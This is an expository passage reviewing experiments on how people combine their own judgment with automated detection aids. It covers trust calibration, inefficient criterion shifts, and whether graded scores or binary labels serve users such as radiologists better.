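Meyer and Kuchar trace the pattern in aided detection back to 1974, when Ingleby asked people to listen for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. Listeners adjusted their criterion to the cue, but less than they should have, except when the cue was very accurate. In that condition, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and follow the cue more, although the sound alone was still better evidence.

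In Murrell's 1977 study, participants searching for the longer line among 16 also responded too weakly to the cue. It helped them only when it showed which group of four lines to search, so it may have helped more by directing their eyes than by changing their criterion. In Meyer's 2001 study of a simulated production task, participants used a continuous reading and a red or green light to decide whether to produce. They gave more weight to more informative lights, though still too little. They kept responding to the lights even when these had no connection with the state of the system.

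Distrust of machines alone does not explain this sluggishness, because people give too much weight to useless aids as well as too little to good ones. They act as if every aid were of middling quality. Part of the reason may be social. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people see themselves and the aid as a team, so they follow some of its advice but also try to contribute themselves. This usually produces the wrong weights, because the right weight for each member depends on how good each one is.

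### Shifting a criterion or giving way

Participants might have settled disagreements at random instead of shifting their criteria, like the coin-tossing radiologist described earlier, though not necessarily with even odds. Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts and got almost identical scores on a measure of fit that penalises complexity (2375 for the two criteria and 2374 for random deference, where lower is better). They preferred the two criteria as more plausible, because random deference fitted the data only if people's rates of giving way were spread evenly from never to always.

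The two accounts differ on what people do when they are confident. A person with two criteria overrules the aid when their own evidence is strong. A person who defers at random is as likely to defer to the aid when sure as when guessing, which wastes their own evidence.

Undersized criterion shifts seem to explain only roughly half of the observed shortfall. For someone with a d' of 2.2, criteria at −0.54 and 0.60 would bring the pair to a d' of about 3.0, compared with a label ceiling of about 3.4. The rest of the shortfall must come from differences between people that the average hides, from people looking less carefully when they have an aid, or from people deferring to it at random on some trials.

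Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found evidence that people mix strategies. Their participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The task was easier for one group, whose signal and noise readings were further apart. The researchers fitted a two-criteria model, a random-deference model, and a mixture in which people choose at random between these two strategies on every trial, and the mixture fitted best. If this is right, teaching people to move their criteria further would remove only part of the inefficiency.

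### Too much trust and too little

When users adjust their criterion too little in response to the label, how much performance suffers depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust as the distance between the user's two criteria, one for each label, divided by the optimal distance, with both distances in log likelihood ratios. At a value of 1, the user trusts the aid as much as is optimal. At 0, the user ignores the label, and the pair performs like the person alone. As the value grows, the user overrules the label less often, and the pair's performance approaches the machine's.

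A set of curves shows the result. The table lists some calculated points for balanced stakes and an aid with a midpoint threshold.

| Trust, relative to what the aid deserves | Combined d': person 2, aid 1 | Combined d': both 1 | Combined d': person 1, aid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (label ignored) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
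| 3 | 1.76 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited (label copied) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

When the person and the detector are equally good, no amount of misplaced trust makes the pair worse than either alone. When they differ, the pair beats its better member only within a narrow range of trust, and whether too much or too little trust does more harm depends on which member is better. A radiologist who is better than the software loses a lot by trusting it three times as much as warranted, but almost nothing by trusting it half as much as warranted. If the software is better, half the warranted trust brings the pair's score down to 1.86, below the software's own 2.00, while twice the warranted trust lowers it by only 0.06.

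Bartlett and McCarley's participants trusted their aid about half as much as was warranted, even though it was better at the task than most of them. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people also trusted the aid too little whenever it had more than minimal sensitivity. This common error therefore does almost no harm when the software is weak but a lot when it is strong. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that, at least for detection, using the better detector alone will often outperform a badly weighted combination. They add that an aid can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as saving the user effort.

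### Reliable aids and hard tasks

If people shift their criteria by about the same amount regardless of the aid's quality, their efficiency should fall as aids improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's discrimination, yet people were close to optimal with the 60% aid and highly inefficient with the better ones.

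The irony arises because the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, as *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) explains for the same experiment. The following table shows how efficient a person with a d' of 2.2 would be if they ignored the label.

| Aid is right | Label ceiling | Efficiency of someone who ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 2.24 | 98% |
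| 85% of the time | 2.79 | 79% |
| 96% of the time | 3.74 | 59% |

High efficiency with a weak aid is therefore not evidence of skill. The experiment does show that people relied on the better aids less than they should have, which is the case that matters to buyers of good software.

Task difficulty has a similar effect, because a less sensitive person should shift their criteria further. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, a person with a d' of 2.2 should move each criterion 1.2 standard deviations from the midpoint, but a person with a d' of 1 should move it 2.6. If both move it by 0.57, the first person's aided d' is about 0.3 below the label ceiling (3.0 instead of 3.4). The second's is about 1.1 below it (1.9 instead of 3.0), and they would have done far better by copying the aid.

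*Leaving money on the table* tested both predictions together. Each of its 127 participants performed a detection task with and without an aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between groups. Aided performance was below the optimum throughout, most of all with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The study attributes this to people not relying more on the aid when it improves or when the task gets harder. In an earlier experiment by Botzer, Meyer and Parmet, which Meyer and Kuchar describe, people likewise did not respond more strongly to the cues when lower contrast made the items harder to inspect.

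People may also need an aid's reliability to stay constant to learn how reliable it is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with aids of different reliability. When the researchers mixed the reliabilities within a block of trials instead of presenting them in separate blocks, the aid's reliability affected performance less, and whether its cue was correct on that trial affected performance more.

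People did worse in a simulated baggage search, which is closer to real work than the abstract dot task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022), participants looked for knives in coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags. The aid was again right 93% of the time and gave its answer as text. Participants' performance was closest to the coin toss, the least efficient model in the comparison. A pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin has hit and false-alarm rates halfway between the person's and the aid's, so when the aid is better, the pair loses half of the aid's advantage over the person.

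Boskemper and colleagues ran three experiments that varied when the aid's answer appeared relative to the image, how certain participants were about what the target looked like, and how common knives were. None of these changes made much difference to how efficiently participants used the aid. Bartlett and colleagues found the same low efficiency in face matching, where aided performance was again closest to the least efficient models they tested.

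The kind of error the aid makes may matter less than its overall reliability. In another baggage-search study in Bartlett's thesis, the aid was right 95% of the time, and the researchers varied whether its errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms. False alarms harmed human performance no more than misses did. This contrasts with the cry wolf experiments described earlier, but most alarms in those experiments were false, and people have much less reason to ignore an aid that is right 95% of the time.

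### When the person and the aid share evidence

In the dot task, the aid's errors were unrelated to the picture. Few experiments have tested what people do when they and the aid make the same errors. Elvers and ElRif found that human-alarm systems became less sensitive as this overlap grew, and they thought the overlapping conditions were probably more like real life.

When a person's observations overlap with the aid's, the best sensitivity the two can reach together also falls, so lower sensitivity doesn't have to mean that the person uses the aid less well. A later experiment measured efficiency directly, using a numerical detection task. Some participants made observations that were correlated with the aid's and others did not, but both groups used the aid equally efficiently overall. The contingent criterion model described both groups well.

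Overlap also moves the best criteria closer together. If a radiologist and a machine each have a d' of 1 and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, the radiologist should shift the criterion only three quarters as far as the formula for independent evidence requires. Researchers who apply that formula to people reading real images may therefore overestimate how sluggish they are. The dot experiments guaranteed independence, so overlap cannot explain why people in them shifted their criteria only half as far as they should have.

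People can also make the opposite mistake of counting shared evidence twice, which can make AI assistance harmful, as in the earlier example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Sluggishness partly protects against this error because it reduces the weight people give the label, whether or not the evidence overlaps. How far the two tendencies cancel out in real reviewing is unknown.

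### From students to trained reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from participants in university laboratories. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were 21 or 22 years old on average and spent about 45 minutes on a task they had never seen. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) objects that such studies often use artificial tasks that don't draw on real expertise, and so reveal little about how experts fit AI into work they know well.

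*The importance of assessing both expert and non-expert populations* gives a practical reason for using students: radiologists, security officers and military personnel are hard to recruit, have little time, and are sometimes too few for the research needed. It recommends using groups such as undergraduates to explore ideas from professional work. This is sensible if researchers then test the findings on professionals, but they have done so only occasionally for aided detection. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found only a few studies of automation as a diagnostic aid for baggage screeners, although airports were already using automated explosive detection.

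In several ways, a label is easier to use well in the laboratory than in professional practice. Participants knew how often the aid was right, learned the correct answer after every trial and saw a signal in half the trials. A radiologist may wait months for a diagnosis to be confirmed, if it ever is, and sees signals far less often. But professionals know the task, have some idea of how good they are at it, and may learn over the years where a particular program fails.

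Professionals seem to rely on their own judgment more than novices do, which can help or hurt. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had responded well to students, using yes-or-no labels and explanations from GPT-4, whose labels were up to 88% accurate. People with the labels did better than people without them but worse than the AI alone. Experienced tutors often overruled correct labels, while people with no tutoring experience followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it.

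In a study of skin diagnosis, AI assistance generally improved the accuracy of both clinicians and non-experts, but non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT News).

The trust analysis is consistent with both results. An expert with a high d' should give the label less weight on their own scale of evidence, and should overrule it more often than a beginner should. This is a fault only if experts overestimate their advantage over the machine, as the tutors appear to have done. Overruling the label often protects patients when the program is mediocre, but wastes the program's answers when it is very good.

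The indirect evidence on radiologists is discouraging. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) note that many studies have found no significant improvement in diagnostic accuracy from computer-aided detection, and they suggest that radiologists may not be interpreting its results properly. But even with perfect interpretation, accuracy could fail to improve if the software makes the same errors as the radiologists or is much less accurate than they are.

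*AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, though with large differences between settings. Many professionals therefore probably also give good aids too little weight, as people did in the laboratory, but the size of their shortfall may differ. The figure of 0.65 below the label ceiling comes from students judging coloured dots with an aid whose d' was 3. A hospital would have to measure its own radiologists with and without the flag to know how large their shortfall is.

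## Labels and graded outputs compared in experiments

An ideal user should never do worse with a graded output than with a label, as long as one of the output's cut-offs is the label's threshold. Researchers have tested whether real users benefit from the extra levels by giving people a label in one condition and a graded output in another, with conflicting results.

Many of these experiments used a *likelihood alarm*, a graded alarm whose levels show how likely something is to be wrong. A typical one has three levels: green for no alarm, yellow for a warning that is often false, and red for an alarm that is usually true.

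### Likelihood alarms in multitask experiments

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed alarms that indicate how likely a signal is in *Likelihood alarm displays*. Participants in their experiment mainly did a tracking task. They also watched a display of four numbers and decided whether the numbers came from a signal or from noise, while a simulated monitoring system showed them the likelihood of a signal. The likelihood display could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

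Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that this experiment had only four participants and that the likelihood alarm did better than a binary one only under high workload. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the benefit was limited to the alerted task, and tracking did not improve.

*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) reports a larger effect in a flight simulation with 40 students. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred and manage fuel tanks while an alarm monitored the engines. They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it, which opened a page with more information. In some groups 10% of alarms were true, and in the others 90% were.

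When 10% of alarms were true, the likelihood alarm raised response accuracy to 0.77, from 0.51 with the binary alarm, on a scale where 0.5 means that people respond to true and false alarms alike. The binary alarm looked and sounded the same whether it was true or false, so users had no way to tell which it was. When 90% of alarms were true, accuracy was 0.50 with both types because participants acknowledged nearly every alarm. This was sensible with so few false alarms, and the likelihood alarm's extra levels gave them little reason to respond differently.

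The Berlin experiments used a simulated chemical plant. In the first, by Wiczorek and Manzey, 60 participants calculated and placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every 8 seconds. About 30% of the containers were faulty, and participants could click a button to repair a container. They lost the same number of points for a wrong repair as for a missed fault.

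The binary alarm had a lenient threshold. It went off for 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of its alarms were true. The three-stage alarm flagged the same 68 containers, 16 with a red alarm, of which 88% were true, and 52 with a yellow warning, of which 29% were true.

Half of the participants had no information except the alarm. Among them, those with a binary alarm repaired about two thirds of the containers it flagged. Those with a three-stage alarm repaired 99% of the containers it marked red and 31% of those it marked yellow, and they made fewer wrong decisions than the binary group.

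The other half could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Everyone then made fewer wrong decisions, and the difference between the two alarms disappeared. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of its alarms. People with the three-stage alarm checked 92% of the warnings but 37% of the red alarms, which works out at about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for the binary alarm. The three-stage alarm also led to more completed orders, whether or not participants could check.

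### More stages or a better threshold

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested whether four alarm stages are better than three. They used the same simulated plant, with 44 students who could not check the containers and an alarm with a d' of 1.7. They created the fourth stage by dividing the warnings into 18 amber ones, of which 50% were true, and 34 yellow ones, of which 18% were true.

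The table shows the average responses and the errors they imply for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The calculation assumes that people could not tell containers of the same colour apart, because they had no other information, and that they left the green ones alone.

| Alarm | Containers repaired | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 red | 14 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
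| Three stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 13 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 10 | 9 | 19 | 18 |

The differences in total errors were statistically significant, both between two and three stages and between three and four. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The three groups did not differ significantly in misses, which are usually the more dangerous error, or in the number of orders they completed.

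The last column suggests that the binary alarm was a weak baseline. Only 43% of its alarms were true and both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to ignore it and accept 30 misses. Participants who acted on some of its alarms did worse. With three or four stages, participants could respond only to red and make 18 errors.

A binary alarm with a better threshold would have allowed the same result. When people have no evidence of their own, they can only choose a cut-off on the alarm's output. The best single threshold would lead to about 17 errors, and adding stages could not reduce that number. Wiczorek and colleagues recognized that people with four stages may have benefited from the middle cut-off rather than the number of stages, because they treated yellow almost like green and mostly treated amber like red.

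Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested that explanation with a second binary alarm, set at the middle threshold of the four-stage alarm. It went off for about 34 containers in 100, and 69% of its alarms were true. They compared it with the lenient binary alarm and the three- and four-stage alarms, using data from 59 students in four groups.

The stricter binary alarm gave a significantly higher d' than each of the other three alarms. The four-stage alarm came second and was significantly better than the lenient binary alarm. The three-stage alarm was not significantly better than the lenient one, although it had reduced errors in the earlier experiments.

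People with the stricter alarm also missed the fewest faulty containers, even though their alarm missed about 7 in 100 containers and the lenient alarm missed only 1 in 100. Everyone in the stricter-alarm group had the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, as would happen if they all copied the alarm. People who distrust a lenient alarm can easily ignore more true alarms than a strict threshold would have suppressed.

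An ideal user could have done just as well with the four-stage alarm, since it included the same middle cut-off, but the stricter binary alarm made the better policy obvious. Ten of the 14 people who used the four-stage alarm ignored nearly all the yellow warnings. The other four did not, and responses to amber were mixed.

Other tasks provide little evidence that many levels help more than a few. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which people classified polygons as friend or foe with a binary aid or one with four, six or eight levels. People performed significantly better with four and eight levels than with the binary aid, but the graded aids did not differ significantly from one another. This is consistent with the calculation that the first extra levels recover most of the information lost in a binary label.

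### Graded marks in visual search

Three visual-search experiments from 2016 more closely resemble the work of a radiologist, who looks at the film as well as the software's output. On each trial, people saw six clusters of coloured dots. At most one cluster was a target, with slightly redder dots than the rest. They picked the most suspicious cluster and rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was to be a target.

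A simulated detector also judged each cluster, using a signal independent of the visible colours but about as informative. In the binary condition, it put a grey ring around every cluster above a threshold, which marked 90% of targets and 10% of other clusters. In the graded condition, every cluster had a ring, and a stronger turquoise meant the cluster was more likely to be a target.

In the first experiment, with 15 people and a target on half of the trials, the area under the ROC curve was significantly larger with graded rings than with binary ones, and the graded rings didn't slow people down. This is direct evidence that people can combine a continuous output with what they see, although it doesn't show how close they came to the ideal combination.

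The second experiment, with 12 people, varied the detector's threshold and the prevalence of targets. The lenient binary detector marked 95% of targets and 20% of other clusters, and the strict one marked 80% and 5%. People did significantly better with graded rings than with the lenient detector, but the rings' advantage over the strict one could have been chance (p = 0.10). The pattern was similar whether targets appeared on 50% or 10% of trials. People missed more targets when targets were rare, and the graded rings did not prevent this.

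In the third experiment, 15 people saw clusters marked with coloured asterisks beside them instead of rings. In one condition, only the clusters that the binary detector would have marked had graded marks, and the rest were left white. People did better with these partly graded marks than with binary ones, and not significantly worse than when every cluster had a graded mark. A designer could therefore keep the threshold and grade only the flagged clusters with little loss in performance.

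Graded marks may help in this task because binary marks often leave people with a tie. With a detector that marks 10% of non-targets, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five non-target clusters has a ring as well as the target. The chance is 67% with the lenient detector and 23% with the strict one. When two clusters have identical rings, people have only the dots to choose between them. Graded rings show which cluster the detector rates higher, and people can use that comparison without weighing the detector's evidence against their own.

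The people in these three experiments were not trained searchers, and the clusters were entirely artificial, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for radiologists reading real films.

An earlier search experiment, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010), found no reliable advantage. In it, 115 students looked for one abnormal "cell" among five irregular shapes. Half of the images contained an abnormal cell. Four groups of 23 had an aid with a d' of 2, and a fifth group worked alone.

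The binary aid labeled every trial "abnormal" or "normal" and was right 84% of the time. The three graded aids also had a neutral output for uncertain cases. They labeled 82%, 64% and 47% of trials as abnormal or normal, and those labels were right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time, respectively. People with an aid did better than people without one. People with a graded aid did slightly better than people with the binary aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The differences among the three graded aids were not significant either.

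Even ideal users would have gained little from the graded aids. For someone with an unaided d' of 1, the highest possible accuracy is 84.8% with the binary aid and 86.1%, 84.9% and 81.9% with the graded aids, ordered from the smallest share of neutral outputs to the largest. The third graded aid is worse than the binary aid because it gives a neutral output on more than half of the trials, including many where its evidence is useful. The guarantee for ideal users doesn't apply to it because neither of its two cut-offs matches the binary aid's threshold. On average, the graded aids allow 84.3%, slightly less than the binary aid. For someone with a d' of 2, their average is about half a percentage point higher than the binary aid's.

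Swanson's comparison of the binary aid with the average of the graded ones was therefore unlikely to reveal a benefit. The experiment is better evidence that a badly placed third level has little value than that people cannot use a third level.

### Experiments without a benefit

Wickens and Colcombe also compared two-level and three-level alerts in the cockpit experiments described earlier, and every pilot used both. The two-level alert showed a red border or played the words "conflict conflict". The three-level alert added an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at about the threshold distance between a conflict and a safe pass.

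In the first experiment, adding a third alert level did not change the pilots' sensitivity to conflicts, but it raised their tracking error by about 7%. They responded faster with three levels when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, which used a more lenient threshold, three levels lowered sensitivity when tracking was hard. The higher tracking error in the first experiment and the slower responses in the second came mainly from the visual alerts.

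These results count against three-level alerts, but they say less about the value of extra information, because the third level seems to have added none. From the event counts in the paper, one can calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier:

| Experiment | Two-level alert | Three-level alert |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Second | 0.45 nats | 0.44 nats |

Adding an amber alert gave the pilots another kind of alert to interpret without giving them more evidence about which aircraft were dangerous. Amber was almost uninformative, with 10 conflicts and 11 safe passes in the first experiment and 10 of each in the second. Adding it would still have been useful if red alerts and silence had become much more reliable, but they did not. In the first experiment, 78% of red alerts were true with two levels and 81% with three.

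Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a likelihood alarm, since its levels reflected the distance between aircraft rather than how likely the danger was to be real. Colcombe tested three-stage alerts again in a dissertation with four experiments, adding a memory task as an alternative to tracking. A more lenient threshold worsened performance on the tracking and memory tasks, and the likelihood alerts did not offset this decline.

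In the blue-and-orange dot task, people did no better when the aid showed the strength of its evidence along with its answer than when it showed the answer alone. Bartlett and McCarley's follow-up compared display formats, but every format showed both the answer and the strength of the evidence, so it did not test a graded output against a label again.

The most negative result comes from Zhou's simulation of subway security, in which 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for forbidden items such as knives and guns. These items appeared in 30% of the bags. The alarm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each accuracy level. Each student judged 100 bags with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a four-level alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

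With the binary alarm, d' rose as the aid became more reliable. With the four-level alarm, d' rose as reliability increased from 70% to 80%, then fell to 1.87 at 90%. That is lower than the aid's d' of 2.56 alone, and significantly lower than the d' of about 2.8 with the binary alarm. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability.

Zhou suggests that the additional messages confused and stressed participants, who could simply have followed the aid. But at 90% reliability, only about 16 bags in 100 had one of the two uncertain messages. Someone who copied "Danger" and "Safe" and guessed on those 16 would make about 12 errors in 100 bags, while a d' of 1.87 corresponds to at least 15, so confusion about the uncertain messages cannot explain the whole drop. Participants must also have overruled correct "Danger" and "Safe" messages, perhaps because the uncertain ones reduced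 their overall trust in the aid.

Chance could also explain the result. The comparison at 90% depends on six people, and one or two who misunderstood the four-level alarm could have lowered the average considerably. The result is a reason to test graded alarms on very reliable aids before introducing them, but it does not yet justify avoiding them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people could see besides the alarm and in whether they had another task to do.

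| Experiment | Evidence besides the alarm | Other task | Result with graded output, compared with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Bustamante, 10% of alarms true | None before responding | Yes | More accurate responses |
| Clark and Bustamante, 90% of alarms true | None before responding | Yes | No difference |
| Wiczorek and Manzey, no checking | None | Yes | Fewer errors, more orders |
| Wiczorek and Manzey, with checking | A conclusive check | Yes | Same errors, more orders |
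| Wiczorek and colleagues | None | Yes | Fewer errors |
| Zirk and colleagues, lenient label | None | Yes | Higher d' with four stages, no significant gain with three |
| Zirk and colleagues, strict label | None | Yes | Lower d' |
| Search for coloured clusters | Own view | No | Larger ROC area |
| Swanson | Own view | No | No significant difference |
| Wickens and Colcombe | Own view | Yes | No general gain, some costs |
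| Zhou | Own view | No | Lower d' at 90% reliability, no significant difference otherwise |

In the experiments where people had no other evidence, whether a graded alarm did better than a binary one depended largely on the binary alarm's threshold. The graded alarm did better than a lenient binary alarm whose output was nearly useless for the decision, and worse than a stricter one. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, in which a likelihood alarm with a lenient first threshold was no better than a binary alarm that tended to miss problems. These experiments show that extra levels can make up for a poorly chosen threshold. Because the participants had no evidence of their own, the experiments could not test whether people combine such evidence with a graded output.

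This explanation does not cover the search for coloured clusters. In that task, changing the binary detector's threshold had no significant effect, and on average the graded rings were better than the two binary versions.

The benefit of a graded alarm depends on how much people can learn by checking the raw data. If a check is conclusive, as it was in the chemical plant, people can reach the right answer with either a binary or a graded alarm, and the graded alarm only saves time by letting them skip checks on the most reliable alarms. If a check is inconclusive, a graded alarm can also improve accuracy. Yet in a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, which Wiczorek and Manzey discuss, extra readings improved decisions with a binary alarm but not with a likelihood alarm. The readings left at least 12% uncertainty, and people who already had the likelihood information may not have thought the readings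 were worth the effort.

The last four rows of the table are the most relevant to a radiologist, whose own look at a film is also inconclusive. Those rows also have the most mixed results. A graded output is valuable to an ideal user because that user has other evidence to combine with it, but having that evidence also makes the job harder for real users.

Workload does not explain why graded outputs helped in some experiments and not in others. Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit only when the other task was hard, while Wickens and Colcombe found costs in that same condition. People searching for coloured clusters benefited even though they had no other task. A graded alarm can reduce work if it lets people skip something, such as checks on red alarms. But an amber alert that is right half the time adds work, because the pilot has to look at the traffic display anyway.

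Low prevalence plausibly explains the large benefit that Clark and Bustamante found when 10% of alarms were true. When signals are rare, most alarms from a lenient detector are false, and extra levels help people find the few worth answering. But this benefit depends on the detector's threshold, not on prevalence alone. For an ideal user with evidence of their own, the advantage of grades hardly depends on prevalence. In the running example with a midpoint threshold, showing the score removes about 19% of the pair's errors when half of the films show a collapsed lung, and about 20% when one in ten does.

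The search for coloured clusters fits this calculation, since the graded rings had a similar advantage at both prevalences. Neither result is much evidence of what people do when signals are very rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, a far lower rate than in any condition in the table.

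Differences in display might explain why people used the coloured rings but not the numbers in the dot task. The rings surrounded the objects people were judging, while the number appeared for one second before the picture, so people had to remember it. In Swanson's experiment, the aid's message appeared for only a fifth of a second before the image, and the neutral message, "Waiting for sample…", sounds more like a missing answer than an uncertain one.

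However, changing the display within a task has made little difference. The graded output still helped when asterisks replaced the rings, and none of the formats tried by Bartlett and McCarley solved the problem in the dot task. A more likely explanation is that the two tasks require people to use the grade differently. In the cluster task, they can compare objects and choose the one with the stronger colour. In the dot task, they see only one picture and have to decide how much weight to give a "2.14" against their own impression. Radiologists could likewise compare several graded marks on a mammogram, but they would have to weigh a single score for a chest X-ray against their own reading.

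## When a label may serve better than a score

The theory so far gives a short argument for showing radiologists the software's score:

1. Anyone who has the score and knows the threshold also has the label.
2. Extra information cannot lower the performance of a user who makes ideal use of it.
3. Therefore the software should show the score.

The second premise applies only to ideal users, so the conclusion may not hold for real radiologists. In the dot task, people did not do measurably better when they saw a number beside the label, and graded alarms sometimes worked less well than a binary alarm with a well-chosen threshold. Whether a label is the better choice depends on how badly people use a score and whether they use a label any better.

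### How much misweighting a score can tolerate

Suppose the radiologist and the software each have a d' of 1, their errors are independent and the stakes are balanced. An ideal radiologist adds x and y. One who gives the score k times its proper weight adds x + ky instead. This sum averages 0 in healthy films and 1 + k in films with a collapsed lung, and its variance is 1 + k² in both, so

combined d' = (1 + k) / √(1 + k²)

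An ideal user of the label reaches 1.30. The user of the score exceeds that for any k between about 0.4 and 2.5, so the score is still the better choice when its user misweights it moderately.

That comparison is still biased towards the label, because it sets a flawed user of the score against a perfect user of the label, and people misjudge labels too. In the table, both users multiply the log likelihood ratio of the score or label they see by the same factor.

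| Weight given, relative to the proper weight | Score, both d' 1 | Label, both d' 1 | Score, radiologist 1, software 2 | Label, radiologist 1, software 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.12 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

The score does better than the label in every row. In the dot task, people gave the label roughly half the proper weight. A radiologist who underweights the stronger software this much still does better than the software's own 2.00 when given its score, but worse when given its label.

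A label serves better only if people use the score worse than they would use the label. A radiologist who gives a score a quarter of its proper weight (d' = 1.21) does slightly worse than one who gives a label half (d' = 1.23). Inconsistency is a greater danger than steady bias, because a radiologist who consistently underrates the score can keep most of its benefit, while one who treats a 2.1 differently from one film to the next may lose it. If converting the score into a weight adds random error with variance v, the combined d' is 2/√(2 + v), which falls to 1.30 when v is only 0.37, less than a fifth of the variance already in the sum.

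### Scores that are wrong or drift

A score expressed as a probability is *calibrated* if, for example, 60% of the films with a score of 60% show a collapsed lung. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even perfectly calibrated scores can defeat a sensible user. Suppose 400 films divide evenly among four groups, with these numbers of collapsed lungs in each 100:

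| Radiologist's own suspicion | Software's score 40% | Software's score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 80 |
| High | 70 | 40 |

The scores are calibrated, since the columns average 40 and 60. The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, since the rows average 45 and 55. But a collapse is less likely when the score is high and the radiologist is suspicious than when only one of these is true, perhaps because skin folds both raise the score and make the radiologist suspicious.

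The best decisions are yes for the groups with 80 and 70 collapses and no for the other two, which gets 300 films right. A sensible radiologist would never make those decisions, because if they said yes to a film with low suspicion and a score of 60%, they would also say yes to one with the same score and higher suspicion. A radiologist who reasons this way can get at most 280 right.

Hiding the score does not solve this problem, because a label with its threshold at 50% separates the same two columns. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead propose *human alignment*, which requires that the true chance should not fall when neither the user's confidence nor the software's falls. If the scores meet this condition exactly, a sensible user can reach the optimum. If they miss it by a small amount α, and right answers count 1 and wrong ones 0, the best sensible rule loses at most 2.5α in accuracy.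 When α is 0.02, that is at most 5 percentage points.

One way to align the scores is to calibrate the software separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, it would show 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on how suspicious the radiologist was. This would require the radiologist to record that suspicion before seeing the score. In data from four decision tasks with real people, better-aligned scores were associated with better decisions, although the tasks may also have differed in other ways.

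The label has a more genuine advantage when scores drift. Suppose a new X-ray machine raises every score by the same amount and nobody notices. The radiologist and the software each have a d' of 1, half the films show a collapsed lung, and the radiologist keeps using rules that were ideal before the change.

| Rise in every score, in standard deviations | Correct with the score | Correct with the label |
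|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 74.2% |
| 0.5 | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% | 67.8% |

The label is better once the rise in scores exceeds about 1.15 standard deviations. A flag multiplies the radiologist's odds by at most 2.24, however wrong the underlying score is, while the error a score introduces into the radiologist's judgment can grow with the error in the score. But a shift that large is a reason to repair the software, because by then it has lost most of its benefit in either format.

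### Reading time and effort

People take longer to use a score than a label. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that loan specialists spent 42.6 seconds on an application when an AI gave a yes or no, about 3 seconds less than when it gave a probability. If a score also added 3 seconds per film, a radiologist would spend 50 more minutes on 1,000 films. In the example where both d' values are 1, ideal use of the score would add 18 correct decisions over those films. The extra time might well be worth it in a hospital, but it might not be in a busy cockpit.

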